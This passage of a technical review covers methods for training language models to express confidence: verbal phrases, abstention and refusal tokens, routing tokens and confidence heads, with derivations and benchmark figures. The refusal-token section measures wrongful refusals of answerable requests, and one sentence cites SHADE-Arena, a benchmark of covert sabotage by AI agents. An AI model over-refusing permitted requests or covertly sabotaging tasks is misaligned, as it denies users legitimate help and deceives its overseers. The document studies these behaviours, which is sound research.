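A developer can also train a model to state its confidence in numbers and convert them to words afterwards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train the model to attach a number to each sentence, and a second model then rewrites the text with suitable phrases. On a refined version of the faithfulness score, Qwen3-8B got 0.83 with numbers and 0.83 with words, and Llama-3.1-8B got 0.84 and 0.82. The conversion barely changed the scores, but it requires another model call for every response. Liu and colleagues also retrained Qwen3-8B with Eikema's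 method. Faithfulness rose from 0.54 to 0.67, but accuracy fell from 55% to 38%. In the original experiments on OLMo2, accuracy had fallen by at most 3.6 percentage points.

### Words that already have a meaning

A model has seen "likely" many times before confidence training. This could help it learn the report, or hinder it if the word's usual meaning differs from the new one. The few direct tests found small effects. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on five categories from "lowest" to "highest" and found that replacing these with meaningless names worked slightly better. Words and numbers performed about equally well. Eikema and colleagues replaced all nine of their phrases with others, such as "doubtful" and "good chance", and faithfulness rose from 0.78 to 0.80.

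The choice of phrase matters more to readers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) asked people in seven languages for the lowest and highest probability that a phrase could mean. The ranges averaged 0.22 to 0.29 wide, about as wide as one category on a four-word scale. A ten-phrase scale may therefore help software more than it helps people. Japanese readers also gave high-certainty phrases lower probabilities than readers of the other languages did.

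In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) represent each certainty phrase as a distribution over probabilities. "Maybe" could be a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. For long texts, *Linguistic Calibration of Longform Generations* fine-tunes a model, then uses reinforcement learning to reward text that lets a reader make calibrated predictions.

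### What coarseness alone costs

Even a perfectly trained report loses some information when it has only a few categories. To calculate the loss, suppose the true chance of being right, *p*, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The report has *K* categories of equal width, the model always picks the correct category, and each category's value is its midpoint, *m*.

The expected squared error for one answer is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*m* − *p*)², as in the derivation for numeric reports. The first term averages 1/6 and would remain with an exact report. The second is the cost of rounding. The distance *x* from the midpoint is spread evenly over an interval of width 1/*K*, so the added Brier loss is

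$$K\int_{-1/(2K)}^{1/(2K)} x^2\,dx = \frac{1}{12K^2}$$

For AUROC, take two answers whose chances of being right are *a* and *b*, with *a* larger. An exact report ranks them correctly if the first is right and the second wrong, which has probability *a*(1 − *b*). It ranks them incorrectly in the reverse case, which has probability *b*(1 − *a*). If both answers are in the same category, they tie and earn half a win in either case. The tie therefore costs

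$$\frac{a(1-b) - b(1-a)}{2} = \frac{a-b}{2}$$

Two random answers share a category with probability 1/*K*. Their chances then differ by 1/(3*K*) on average, because two random points on a line are a third of its length apart. The average cost over all pairs is 1/(6*K*²). But AUROC counts only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, which are half of all pairs, so the cost doubles to 1/(3*K*²). With a single category, everything ties and the AUROC is 1/2. Since the cost is then 1/3, an exact report must have an AUROC of 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, and in general

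$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{5}{6} - \frac{1}{3K^2}$$

| Categories | Added Brier loss | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 0.796 |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.820 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.830 |
| Exact report | 0 | 0.833 |

These figures help distinguish the effect of having fewer confidence levels from the effect of worse learning. If a model reaches an AUROC of 0.80 when trained to state its confidence in numbers and 0.72 when trained to use three words, the coarser scale accounts for about 0.04 of the gap, and something else must explain the other 0.04.

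Using categories lowers AUROC more when the true chances are bunched together. If they all lie between 0.8 and 1, an exact report has an AUROC of about 0.69. Three equal categories would put every answer in "high", and the AUROC would drop to 0.5. A developer can measure this drop on real data by sorting a numeric report into the same categories as the verbal one and recalculating its AUROC.

### One word for everything, or the wrong number for a word

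Models often use only part of the scale they are given. In *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 rated the sentiment of 50 groups of words about a product and stated their confidence as low, medium or high. Neither model had been trained to state its confidence. On average, GPT-4o chose high for 42 groups, medium for eight and low for none. Claude 3.5 used all three levels, choosing high for 31 groups, medium for eight and low for 11.

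The AUROC calculation also works for unequal categories. If category *k* holds a share $w_k$ of the answers, grouping lowers the AUROC by one third of the sum of the $w_k^3$. If the chances of being correct are evenly spread, an 84–16 split like GPT-4o's would limit the AUROC to 0.63, even if every answer in the higher category belonged there. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) screens for extreme cases by rejecting a run if more than 95% of the reports fall on one side of 0.5.

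A lopsided distribution of confidence phrases isn't always a fault. After Eikema and colleagues trained OLMo2 13B to weave such phrases into its answers, it used "impossible" or "almost impossible" for 54% of its answers on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things, but it answered only 22% of the questions correctly. Comparing the distribution with that of the training targets is a better test than checking whether it is lopsided.

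The other common failure comes from the table that turns words into numbers. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to choose confidence phrases on science questions, then scored the same kind of report with two different tables. The ECE was 0.148 when the phrases' values came from a survey of people and 0.028 when they came from each phrase's measured accuracy on separate questions. Their measure of ranking barely changed (0.835 and 0.828), so most of the apparent miscalibration came from the table.

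A mismatched table can also make one format look better than another. Wang, Lam and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state its confidence in its TruthfulQA answers as either a phrase or a probability. The ECE was 0.22 for phrases and 0.52 for probabilities, but after a standard rescaling both had an ECE of 0.11 and a Brier score of 0.20.

If the table puts the phrases in the wrong order, ranking gets worse too. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled human values for 115 phrases and then fitted new values to GPT-4o's accuracy. People put "very likely" at 0.853, but the fitted value was 0.355. On grade-school mathematics, the new values raised the AUROC from 0.41, worse than chance, to about 0.6. The fit used only 300 questions per dataset, so the fitted value of exactly 0 for "likely" probably reflects a small number of examples more than a stable meaning.

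Refitting the numerical values assigned to phrases helps software, but a person who reads "very likely" will still interpret it as usual. Wang, Lam and colleagues therefore change which phrases the reader sees. For example, their method might replace 30% of a model's uses of "likely" with "maybe". On science questions, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Gemini 1.5 Pro's phrases from 0.17 to 0.06 without retraining the model.

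## Adding special tokens for abstaining or marking confidence

A new token has no meaning before training, so its meaning depends on where the developer puts it in the training examples. If it replaces the answer, the user gets no answer when the model writes it, and may lose a correct one if the model misjudges. If it follows the answer, it serves as a label that a person or software can use to decide what to do with the answer.

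### A token that competes with the answer

Cohen and colleagues use ordinary text to train their abstention token, IDK. The model continues its pre-training on a sample of The Pile, a large public text collection, and nobody has to write questions or grade answers. At each position, training compares the model's prediction with the token that really comes next, the gold token. If the gold token is the model's top choice, the main loss is the usual cross-entropy. Otherwise, part of the target moves from the gold token to IDK:

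$$\lambda = \Pi\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{gold}}}{p_{\max}}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -(1-\lambda)\ln p_{\text{gold}} - \lambda \ln p_{\text{IDK}}$$

The uncertainty factor λ is the share of the target probability that moves from the gold token to IDK, $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the model's top choice, and Π is the cap on λ, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.5. Suppose the model gives the gold token a probability of 0.1 and its top choice 0.4. Then λ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.1/0.4) = 0.375, so the target is 0.375 on IDK and 0.625 on the gold token. If the gold token instead had a probability of 0.39, close to the top choice's, the target on IDK would be only 0.0125.

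With this cap, IDK never has a larger target than the gold token. The model can still learn to give IDK the highest probability, because the gold token varies from text to text while IDK stays the same. Suppose the model's best guess is right with probability *p*, and the other possibilities are spread thinly over many tokens. The guess gets the whole target when it is right, and IDK gets almost half when the guess is wrong. On average, the guess gets *p* and IDK gets about (1 − *p*)/2, which is larger if *p* is below one third. By this rough calculation, a cap of Π sets an abstention threshold of Π/(1 + Π) during training. An extra loss term, which penalizes any probability on IDK when the top choice is right, should lower the threshold somewhat.

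The largest model they used was Mistral-7B, from 2023, which they trained on about 1 billion tokens and tested on completing factual sentences. The original model always answers, so its precision and recall both equal its accuracy. The last column is recall divided by precision.

| Test set | Accuracy before | Precision after | Recall after | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1% | 71.1% | 40.6% | 57% |
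| LAMA T-REx | 71.2% | 88.5% | 65.5% | 74% |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8% | 72.0% | 44.3% | 62% |
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 72.5% | 52.0% | 72% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 78.1% | 20.5% | 26% |

On TriviaQA, the model abstained on 28% of questions with no net loss of correct answers. On PopQA, it abstained on about three quarters of questions and lost more than 40% of its correct answers. Cohen and colleagues call the loss of recall small, which is true of TriviaQA but not of PopQA.

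Training Mistral on the same sample with ordinary cross-entropy hardly changed its accuracy, so the improvement didn't come from reading more text. Another method, which samples several answers and abstains unless more than half agree in meaning, came fairly close to IDK-tuning, with a precision of 68.5% on TriviaQA and 68.7% on PopQA and nearly the same recall. IDK-tuning did better with a single response, but it needs a compute-intensive round of training first. None of these comparisons tests the special token against an ordinary word trained with the same loss.

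To look for interference, Cohen and colleagues had the model summarize texts and used ROUGE-L to measure the overlap with reference summaries. The scores fell only slightly, from 17.5 to 17.2 on legal texts, from 14.1 to 14.0 on online posts and from 37.2 to 36.9 on 5G specifications. However, the researchers ignored the IDK token here because the model was likely to produce it somewhere in a long text. The results therefore suggest that the model can still summarize when software blocks the token, but not what happens when the token is active.

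The training also affected the model's answers in ordinary words. In a sample of 200 outputs without the correct answer, 16% were abstentions in words such as "unknown", and another 9% were wrong answers to questions that the original model got right. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found that after IDK-tuning, the model's early layers carried clearer signals of uncertainty, and that these signals generalized better.

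### Starting a new token without letting it take over

A new token may start with too low a probability for stable training, or the model may end up writing it everywhere.

Cohen and colleagues initialize the IDK token with a random vector. In Pythia-410m, this gave IDK an initial probability below 5 × 10⁻⁹. The negative logarithm of 5 × 10⁻⁹ is about 19, so even a modest target on IDK adds a lot to the loss. In the two smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, the probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. The loss became very large, and the models drifted towards giving every token the same probability. At the worst point, none of the 160-million-parameter model's predictions were correct. Both models partly recovered but remained worse than before training. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a better starting vector, or a small initial bias towards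 IDK, might prevent this.

Training with the new loss but without the cap and the extra penalty caused the opposite failure, in which the model learned to put most of its probability on IDK regardless of the text. The formula suggests why this can reinforce itself. Once IDK is the top choice, the gold token counts as a miss even if it is more probable than every other ordinary word, and more of the target shifts to IDK.

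Chuang and colleagues start their confident and unconfident tokens from the average of the existing token vectors. A token's raw score is the product of the hidden state and the token's output vector, so an averaged output vector gives the new token the average of the existing raw scores. This keeps the initial score from being extreme, but the token's initial probability is still at most one divided by the vocabulary size, or about 0.0008% for Llama 3. If both tokens start from the same average, they are equally probable, and the confidence score starts at 0.5 for every answer.

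In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) give a "don't know" token an initial probability of about 0.9 by adding a constant to each token's raw score. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the constant would be ln(0.9 × 128,000), or about 11.7, for the new token and about −2.3 for every other token. Training worked better with initial probabilities of at least 0.9 than with lower ones.

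Their loss avoids the collapse into constant abstention because the token only delays the answer. The model can take up to three extra steps of computation for each token it writes before it has to answer, and abstaining lowers the loss only if the later prediction is better. Unlike IDK, the token is therefore a prediction that more computation will help, which may not be true for a fact the model never learned. The correlation between the token's probability and the improvement at the next step was between 0.16 and 0.38.

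The token's starting probability matters even more in reinforcement learning, which can't reinforce a token that never appears in the model's samples. A developer using reinforcement learning therefore needs to introduce the token first, through a supervised stage or a deliberate bias.

### A pair of tokens after the answer

Chuang and colleagues' method, Self-REF, first has the model answer the training questions. They grade each answer, then append the confident token to the right ones and the unconfident token to the wrong ones. They keep each wrong answer in the training text as context for the confidence report, but mask it so that, as in CalibSFT, only the report counts towards the loss. On OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, masking improved the results for both models they trained.

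The two tokens' probabilities give a confidence score in the same way as those of "Yes" and "No", and cross-entropy would normally push it towards the true chance of being right. But Chuang and colleagues discard some of the wrong answers to keep them from dominating, which raises the score. If *p* is the true chance and the developer keeps a fraction α of the wrong answers, the best score becomes

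$$s = \frac{p}{p + \alpha(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 0.5 and half of the wrong answers kept, *s* is 0.67. This shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, but anyone who reads the score as a probability needs to correct it.

To test the score by routing, they had a small model answer the questions on which it was confident and pass the rest to Llama 3 70B. They measured the smallest share of questions the small model had to pass on for the system to match the large model's accuracy. For Llama 3 8B, this share was 39% on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), 49% on OpenbookQA, 65% on grade-school mathematics and 40% on medical questions. The best alternative, which fine-tunes the model and uses the probability of its answer as the confidence, had to pass on 90%, 70%, 70% and 80%, respectively.

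Routing rates depend on the small model's accuracy as well as the quality of its confidence score, because a more accurate model can route fewer questions to a larger one. On MMLU, Self-REF had the lowest ECE of the methods tested, 0.040, but its Brier score of 0.320 was worse than both the best alternative's 0.206 and the 0.25 a model would get by always reporting 0.5. Chuang and colleagues conclude that better calibration doesn't guarantee better routing. A good routing rate is also weak evidence that the confidence score is a trustworthy probability.

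To test transfer, they trained the small models on OpenbookQA and used them on MMLU:

| Small model | Share routed after training on MMLU | Share routed after training on OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | about 40% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 70% | 75% |

The paper calls this a slight degradation. That is fair for Mistral, but Llama went from keeping about 60% of the questions to 30%, which halves the number of calls it saves. The cause is unclear. Training on MMLU may have improved the model's answers as well as its confidence tokens, and the routing rate depends on both. Both datasets are also multiple-choice, so the test provides little evidence about transfer to open-ended answers.

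The tokens carried over better to a new task. Chuang and colleagues removed the correct option from half of the questions and tested whether low confidence could identify those questions. The models had never trained on such questions, yet Self-REF detected them better than the other methods on MMLU and OpenbookQA.

A trained token also has to beat the confidence that a developer can get without training. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) compared the average log-probability of an answer's tokens with trained routers on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On unfamiliar questions, the untrained score had an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.833, while the routers were close to chance, at 0.512 to 0.564. Those routers were not special tokens, and Nguyen attributes their failure to learning what the training questions looked like. Self-REF's tokens can also take the answer into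 account, so they may be less vulnerable. Untrained probabilities did badly in Chuang and colleagues' own tests, where Llama 3 8B had to pass on every MMLU question. The better choice can therefore depend on the model and the test, so a developer should check the untrained score on the new subject before training a token.

### Marking doubt with a single token

A model can report its confidence with a single token after the answer if software reads that token's probability. *GrACE* (Zhang, Liu and Patras, 2025) trains a model to end every answer with the same token and uses the token's probability as the confidence score. Because the token always appears, readers can't tell the model's confidence from the text alone.

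They set the targets by training a simple classifier on the hidden states to predict which answers are right. They group answers with similar predictions and use the share of right answers in each group as the target. They then train the model to reduce the squared difference between the token's probability and this target. An ordinary loss on the model's own earlier answers keeps those answers from changing. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B reached an ECE of 0.059 and an AUROC of 0.810, and its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 78.4%. In the other tests, accuracy also stayed within a percentage point of the original.

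The score transferred well between TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. When the model was trained on one and tested on the other, AUROC fell by 3.9 percentage points on average and ECE rose by 3.3. For a separate model that predicted confidence from the text alone, AUROC fell by 16.0 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the two methods also differ in their targets and in which model they train. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, so the shift between them was modest.

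Unlike Cohen and colleagues, *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) puts an IDK token after the answer. The method samples five answers to each training question. If none is right, the training example becomes the correct answer followed by IDK. Each example gets a weight of (5*k* + 1)/6, where *k* is the share of the five samples that were right, so a question the model always gets right counts six times as much as one it never gets right.

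This method and an earlier one, R-Tuning, used the same token on the same model, Llama 3.2 3B, with very different results:

| Test set | Correct answers marked IDK, R-Tuning | Correct answers marked IDK, weighted method |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| MedQA | 75.3% | 21.6% |
| SelfAware (not in training) | 70.7% | 17.1% |

Since the token is the same, the gap must come from the labels and weights. Equal weights alone raised the share from 3.7% to 8.0% on SciQ and from 21.6% to 41.8% on MedQA.

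The same experiments also measured how often answers marked IDK were wrong, which is informative only when compared with the overall error rate. On MedQA, 82.9% of the answers that R-Tuning marked IDK were wrong, compared with about 80% of all its answers, so marking answers at random would have done almost as well. For the weighted method, the figures were 91.2% and 81.5%.

Placing IDK after the answer worked better overall than placing it before the answer or replacing the answer with it, but even at the end the token lowered accuracy. When the developers kept the weights but removed IDK from the training examples, average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 39.2% for Llama and from 40.0% to 41.2% for Qwen2.5-3B. These figures count a correct answer as correct even if IDK follows it, so the models trained with IDK did answer fewer questions correctly.

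The same experiments included SEAL, a method whose IDK token competes with the answer. On two datasets outside the training data, SEAL was about 4 percentage points less accurate than the weighted method. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts any SEAL response containing IDK as wrong.

### Tokens that choose between refusing and responding

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) start every response in the training data with a token, using "refuse" for refusals and "respond" for all other responses. The model first predicts which kind of response is appropriate, then writes it. A refusal may be appropriate because the question has a false premise, the request is dangerous or the answer requires information that the model can't get. The probability of the "refuse" token therefore estimates how likely it is that a refusal is appropriate, which is different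 from the chance that an answer would be wrong.

This study isolates the effect of adding a token better than most, because it trains Llama 3 8B on the same examples with and without the tokens. It tests the models on 1,000 requests that they should refuse and 379 similar ones that they should answer. Adding the tokens raised the main measure, F1 (which combines the precision and recall of the refusals), from 0.918 to 0.940 and reduced wrongful refusals of the answerable requests from 18.2% to 13.3%. Average performance on general benchmarks stayed about the same. When the training data contained no answerable look-alikes, the tokens still raised F1, from 0.900 to 0.914, but the models wrongly refused about a third of the answerable requests with or without them. The experiment doesn't compare the new tokens with ordinary words in the same position, so a plain "Refuse:" might have worked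 equally well.

The token doesn't fully determine what follows. The model refused in 1,019 of 1,048 cases after the refuse token, but also in 46 of 323 cases after the respond token. In many of the mismatches after the refuse token, the prompt asked for the model's opinion, and the model said it had none and then described the general consensus. Software that counts refusals by the token alone would miscount these cases.

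### Moving the threshold after training

A special token lets a developer adjust how often a model refuses or defers without retraining it, because software can compare the token's probability with a threshold. If the model is trained to refuse in ordinary words, the developer would normally have to change the training data and train again. Lowering the threshold for the refuse token produces more refusals, both justified and unjustified. In Self-REF, raising the threshold on the confidence score sends more questions to the large model.

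Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refuse tokens, one for each type of request, which lets a user set a separate threshold for each type. They lowered the threshold to 0.1 for the two types that the model refused too rarely. F1 rose from 0.935 to 0.946, while wrongful refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. When they used the same threshold in the version with a single refuse token, wrongful refusals rose from 13.3% to 22.8%. They could test many thresholds without generating full answers because they needed only the first token of each response.

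Adding a constant *b* to the token's raw score has a similar effect, because it multiplies the token's odds by $e^b$. If the model chooses between only two tokens and always picks the more probable one, using a threshold of 0.1 is the same as adding ln 9, or about 2.2.

For routing, the best threshold depends on costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L*, a call to the large model costs *r*, and the large model is right with probability *q*. Passing on a question is worthwhile if (*q* − *p*)*L* is greater than *r*, which gives the rule

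$$p < q - \frac{r}{L}$$

If the large model is right 74% of the time and calling it is a tenth as bad as a wrong answer, the small model should hand over questions it has less than a 0.64 chance of getting right. Applying this threshold to the model's confidence score requires the score to be calibrated. If the developer kept only half of the wrong answers in training, the formula for Self-REF raises the threshold from 0.64 to 0.78.

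A user who only needs to stay within a fixed budget doesn't need calibrated scores. Chuang and colleagues set their thresholds by rank, for example by forwarding the 40% of questions with the lowest scores. Scores may shift on a new subject, so the old threshold could forward far more or far fewer questions than intended. The user can reset the threshold with a sample of new questions, but needs graded answers to measure the system's accuracy at that threshold.

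Like rescaling, moving a threshold can't improve the ranking. It also requires access to the token's probability, so someone who receives only the finished text has to accept the provider's threshold.

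## Reading confidence from a separate head

A head adds nothing to the text, so it can't displace an answer the way an abstention token can. Developers can train only the head, train it together with LoRA, or retrain the whole model with the head attached. Training that can change the hidden states more can better adapt them to predicting correctness, but it also poses a greater risk to the model's other skills.

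### A linear head on a frozen model

The simplest head is a logistic regression. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, fitted one to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They first standardize the hidden state by subtracting each coordinate's average over the training examples and dividing by its standard deviation. If **z** is the standardized hidden state, the confidence is

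$$\hat{p} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z} + b), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

where **w** holds one weight for each coordinate, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A weighted sum of 1.6, including *b*, gives a confidence of 0.83, and a sum of 0 gives 0.5. Gemma's hidden state has 2,304 coordinates, so the head has only 2,305 parameters.

To train the head, the developer runs the model on graded questions, saves the hidden states, and adjusts **w** and *b*. The model's own weights stay fixed, so its answers are the same with or without the head.

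In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues use an even simpler method. They average the hidden states separately for questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong, then draw a line from the wrong average to the right one. A new question's score is the position of its hidden state along that line. The score ranks questions but isn't a probability, so a developer who wants a probability has to fit a conversion from the score. The method worked with as few as 160 graded questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the result from 48,540.

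### Layer, token position and loss

A head can read from any layer. Cencerrado and colleagues compared layers in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Early layers did poorly, and performance leveled off around the middle layers. The best layer was usually between the middle and the end. Many heads read from the final layer, which is simple but may not be the best choice.

What a head can estimate depends on which token it reads, because each hidden state depends only on the text up to that token. A head that reads the last token of the question can estimate whether the model will answer correctly, and one that reads the last token of the answer can also take the answer into account. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, instead read the tokens that contain the exact answer, such as "Canberra" in a longer sentence about Australia. This detected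 errors better than existing methods, but it requires locating those tokens first.

The usual loss is cross-entropy on graded answers, as for yes-or-no reports. Alves and Vermeersch weight right and wrong answers differently, which probably explains why their head was poorly calibrated even though it ranked answers well. Its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and close to chance for a score that the untrained model wrote itself. But its ECE was 0.22, compared with 0.07 for the written score. About 81% of the answers were right, so if the weights give right and wrong answers equal total influence, an answer with an 81% chance of being right gets a score of 0.5. Rescaling the scores could correct this.

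The head's scores also didn't cluster on a few values, as written scores often do. Across 10,705 answers, the head's scores covered a continuous range, while the written score took only eight values. About 65% of the answers passed a threshold of 0.5 on the head's score, and 95% of those were right. However, 98.5% of the test answers came from SQuAD, a dataset in which a supplied passage contains the answer. On the 164 questions from TruthfulQA, the head's AUROC was only 0.62.

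### A head trained together with LoRA

When a developer adds LoRA, the head's errors also adjust the small matrices inside the model, so the hidden states can change to make correctness easier to read. Kapoor and colleagues tested this in 2024 on LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, along with their chat versions. They compared three methods, only two of which use a head:

| Method | What training changes | Source of the score |
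|---|---|---|
| Probe | A small neural network that reads the last layer | Head |
| LoRA | The same network, plus LoRA matrices | Head |
| LoRA + Prompt | LoRA matrices | Probabilities of the tokens "i" (no) and "ii" (yes) |

All three judge an answer that the model has already given. The training data were about 20,000 examples from 16 datasets, with another 2,000 held out for rescaling. Each example had one answer and one grade. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers to open-ended questions. On a sample of subjects, its estimates of the model's accuracy differed from human graders' by 8.7 percentage points on average, so the labels contained some errors. Searching the response for the correct answer gave a difference of 16.8 points.

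The main test was MMLU, in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended version without the answer options. The frozen Probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, good results required changing the hidden states, and LoRA + Prompt did better than Probe. Training on about 1,000 graded examples worked almost as well as training on 20,000, and adding more helped less after about 5,000.

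Kapoor and colleagues conclude that both the LoRA training and the prompt matter. Comparing LoRA with LoRA + Prompt comes closest to isolating the effect of the format, because both use the same examples and change the model in the same way. But the prompt includes an explicit question about whether the answer is correct, and the head's input does not, so the advantage of LoRA + Prompt could come from the question, the tokens, or both.

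They also trained on one question format and tested on the other. Moving from open-ended to multiple-choice questions was easier than the reverse. Probe did not transfer well from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, but LoRA + Prompt did. It also beat a Probe trained on open-ended questions. Probe also differed in using frozen hidden states, so these results don't show that heads transfer worse than tokens.

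LoRA + Prompt did about equally well across broad subject areas, although its training data contained almost no social science. It also gave lower confidence to unanswerable questions. On programming problems, the results depended on the measure:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, LoRA + Prompt | ECE, untrained | ECE, LoRA + Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 0.569 | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.464 |
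| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.662 | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.214 |

The ranking improved for both models, but LLaMA-2 remained badly overconfident on problems it almost never solved. These results support transfer for trained tokens but do not show how the LoRA head would have performed.

To find out what the training teaches, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original grades, so the grades still depended on the question but not on the answer shown with it. LoRA + Prompt did much worse than with the real answers, but still about as well as an ordinary Probe. A classifier that used only general-purpose text embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) was also competitive with Probe. A frozen head can therefore look successful largely by recognizing which questions tend to be hard.

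Training through the model also requires some protection for its language. Kapoor and colleagues penalize the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original model's token probabilities, *P*, and the trained model's, *Q*:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

KL measures how far one distribution is from another, so the penalty is zero when the two models agree. Averaged over six models, it lowered the ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 and raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.702 to 0.716. The system still uses one set of weights to answer and another to judge, which is practical because software can switch the LoRA matrices on and off.

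*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses a more recent LoRA head to judge answers from Qwen3.5-9B. On 536 test items from seven datasets, the head's ECE was 0.093, compared with 0.181 for agreement among five sampled answers. Its ECE rose to 0.171 when measured within each dataset, which prevents opposite errors on different datasets from cancelling. The head was most useful where the model repeated the same mistake. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark about covert sabotage by AI agents, all five samples agreed for 62% of the items. The head scored 0.665 there, compared with 0.560 for sample agreement and an estimated ceiling of 0.900.

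### Retraining the whole model with a head

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, along with a head that estimated P(IK). Training all the weights allows the hidden states to change the most, but a new head with random weights may distort useful features early in training.

The training data came from 30 sampled answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, the data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". With cross-entropy, the copies have the same effect as a single label of 0.67. Because the labels were noisy, training worked better with large batches of 7,680 examples. The head was present at every token, but only its score at the last token counted towards the loss.

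Kadavath and colleagues also considered training the model to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a written percentage (0%, 10%, 20%, ..., 100%). They preferred the head in one respect, because they could easily read its score at any token. But they hoped that putting a few examples in the prompt would greatly improve written reports on new tasks. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they continued with the head, though they thought the written version was worth revisiting. They published no figures for this comparison, so their choice is only weak evidence that heads generalize better than written percentages.

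The 52-billion-parameter model's head was well calibrated on new trivia questions. Kadavath and colleagues then tested it on other tasks and compared it with a head trained on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies a missing word in a story:

| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
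|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Ranking can transfer to a new task without calibration. On arithmetic, the head trained on trivia ranked the problems very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the head trained on all four tasks. On LAMBADA, it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score was far worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always reporting 0.5.

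GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, was new to both heads, so the improvement in its last row is the best evidence that varied training data help with an unfamiliar task. But the scores went from mostly too low to too high, so they were still poorly calibrated. Larger models generally transferred better. None of these tests compares the head with another format, and full fine-tuning makes it impossible to tell how much the original hidden states contributed.

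### Newer tests on unfamiliar subjects

Cencerrado and colleagues' frozen heads give a cleaner view of what the original hidden states contain. They trained on TriviaQA, read the last token of the question, and tested on narrower subjects. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they used:

| Test questions | Head | Classifier on text embeddings | Untrained written confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
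| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

The head transferred well to other factual subjects. In five of the six models, the embedding classifier did better than the head on TriviaQA, but in four of those five, the head did better on all three factual subjects. This suggests that the head used information about the model's own knowledge that wasn't available from the question's meaning alone. On GSM8K, the heads' AUROCs ranged from 0.499 to 0.601 across the six models, and training on more TriviaQA questions didn't help.

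Hidden states may still contain information about harder reasoning, despite the failure on GSM8K. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear head trained on programming tasks reached an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out tasks of the same kind, before the model wrote any code. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. A head can therefore work well on a difficult task when its training includes that task, even if a head trained on trivia would not.

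Other tests also found limited transfer. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, trained small neural networks to judge whether statements were true, then tested them on a different set of facts. The area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.15 to 0.31, to between 0.59 and 0.81, where chance was 0.5. Orgad and colleagues found that heads generalized between tasks that need similar skills, but they didn't find a universal signal of truthfulness. A head can also learn the wrong target, since *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that trained confidence can follow the consistency of a model's outputs more closely than their accuracy.

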